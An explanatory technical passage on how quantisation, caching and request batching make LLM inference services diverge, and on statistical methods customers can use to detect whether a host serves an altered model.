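Quantisation seems to have increased the divergence by making the disturbance larger rather than by producing more near-ties. The disturbance was nearly six times as large at 4 bits as at 16, while the share of near-ties hardly changed.

When Patodiya unpacked the 4-bit weights into a 16-bit file and ran it with the 16-bit software, divergence fell to 33.4%, so most of the increase didn't come from the rounded weights either. The likely source is the way llama.cpp computes with quantised weights. It rounds the activations to 8 bits and uses one routine for up to eight tokens at a time and another for longer stretches. Newly generated text goes through the first routine, but it goes through the second if the server has to process it again. Engines that do this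 arithmetic differently may not show the same increase. In vLLM, the same model at 16 bits diverged in 62.5% of tasks, so a 16-bit model is not necessarily stable.

The 75% figure in *Quantization's 75% Output Divergence Threatens LLM Trust* (Voss, 2026) compares a run with caching to a run without it, but Voss presents it as the chance that a 4-bit agent takes a different path from its previous run. When Patodiya repeated the cached 4-bit run under five random task orders, 20–29% of tasks changed from one run to the next.

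Most of that variation came from a second cache, which stores whole conversations and is on by default in llama.cpp. In a separate pair of tests, 31 of 80 tasks changed between runs with this cache on, and only one did with it off. The server gave the same output whenever it started from the same cached data. The answer therefore depends on what the server has processed before, which a customer cannot see or control.

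The changed answers were not worse on average. On 500 GSM8K problems at 4 bits, caching changed the text of 45% of the answers, but only 12 switched between right and wrong. Nine became right and three became wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent tasks were too hard for these models to show an effect on success, since even the best configuration solved fewer than one in five.

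A commercial service is even less predictable because it processes many customers' requests together, and the grouping also affects the order of the additions. The SGLang engine has an optional mode that removes this variation but runs more slowly.

Shared memory also allows a more serious error, in which the server reads the wrong stored data for a request. Cloudflare built a check that tags each block of the cache and stops a request if the tags don't match. The check slows the service by less than 1%, but Cloudflare doesn't yet use it in every deployment.

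### How a customer can detect a change

The simplest evidence is the host's own precision label. *PublicEndpointQuantization* lists the nine labels used by OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. Eight are precisions, from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating point, and the ninth is "unknown". A label such as "fp4" does not show whether the model was trained for 4 bits or rounded afterwards, and it does not identify the engine or the prompt template.

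Asking a model about its precision doesn't help, because models can't reliably report it. Izawa and colleagues trained a small set of added weights jointly on the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of a model, which learned to report its precision from its internal activations. The reports became unreliable when the researchers used a quantisation method not seen in training, or even changed how many weights shared a scale, because the model had learned to recognise particular methods. Customers also couldn't install the added weights on somebody else's server.

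It is almost impossible to detect quantisation from a single reply, but many replies to the same prompt can reveal a difference. Suppose the original model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and the altered one 50%. With about 400 replies from each, a standard statistical test would detect the difference four times in five. Prompts on which the original model is unsure work best, since quantisation rarely changes an answer given with near certainty. The tester should first compare the official service with itself at different times, to learn how much it varies without any deliberate change.

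Such a test can show that two services differ, but not why, or whether one is worse. To measure harm, the customer needs tasks with known answers. If both services answer the same N questions, and a share F of the answers switch between right and wrong, the smallest net change that the test will detect four times in five is roughly

d = 2.8 × √( F / N )

With F at 5%, the smallest detectable loss is 4.4 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 1.7 points on the 1,319 of GSM8K. Detecting a loss of one point would take about 3,900 questions, and half a point nearly 16,000. A host may therefore truthfully report no detectable loss on a short test even if the model it serves has lost a point or two.

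Ready-made tests save some of the work. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* sends Moonshot's tool-use prompts to any host and compares the replies with the official ones. However, the prompts are public, so a dishonest host could recognise them and answer with a better build of the model.

A test run on one day will miss a fault that appears the next. With sticky routing like Anthropic's, all the questions in a test may also go to a healthy server while other customers get a faulty one. Repeating a smaller test from several accounts over several days is more likely to catch such faults than running one large test in a single session.
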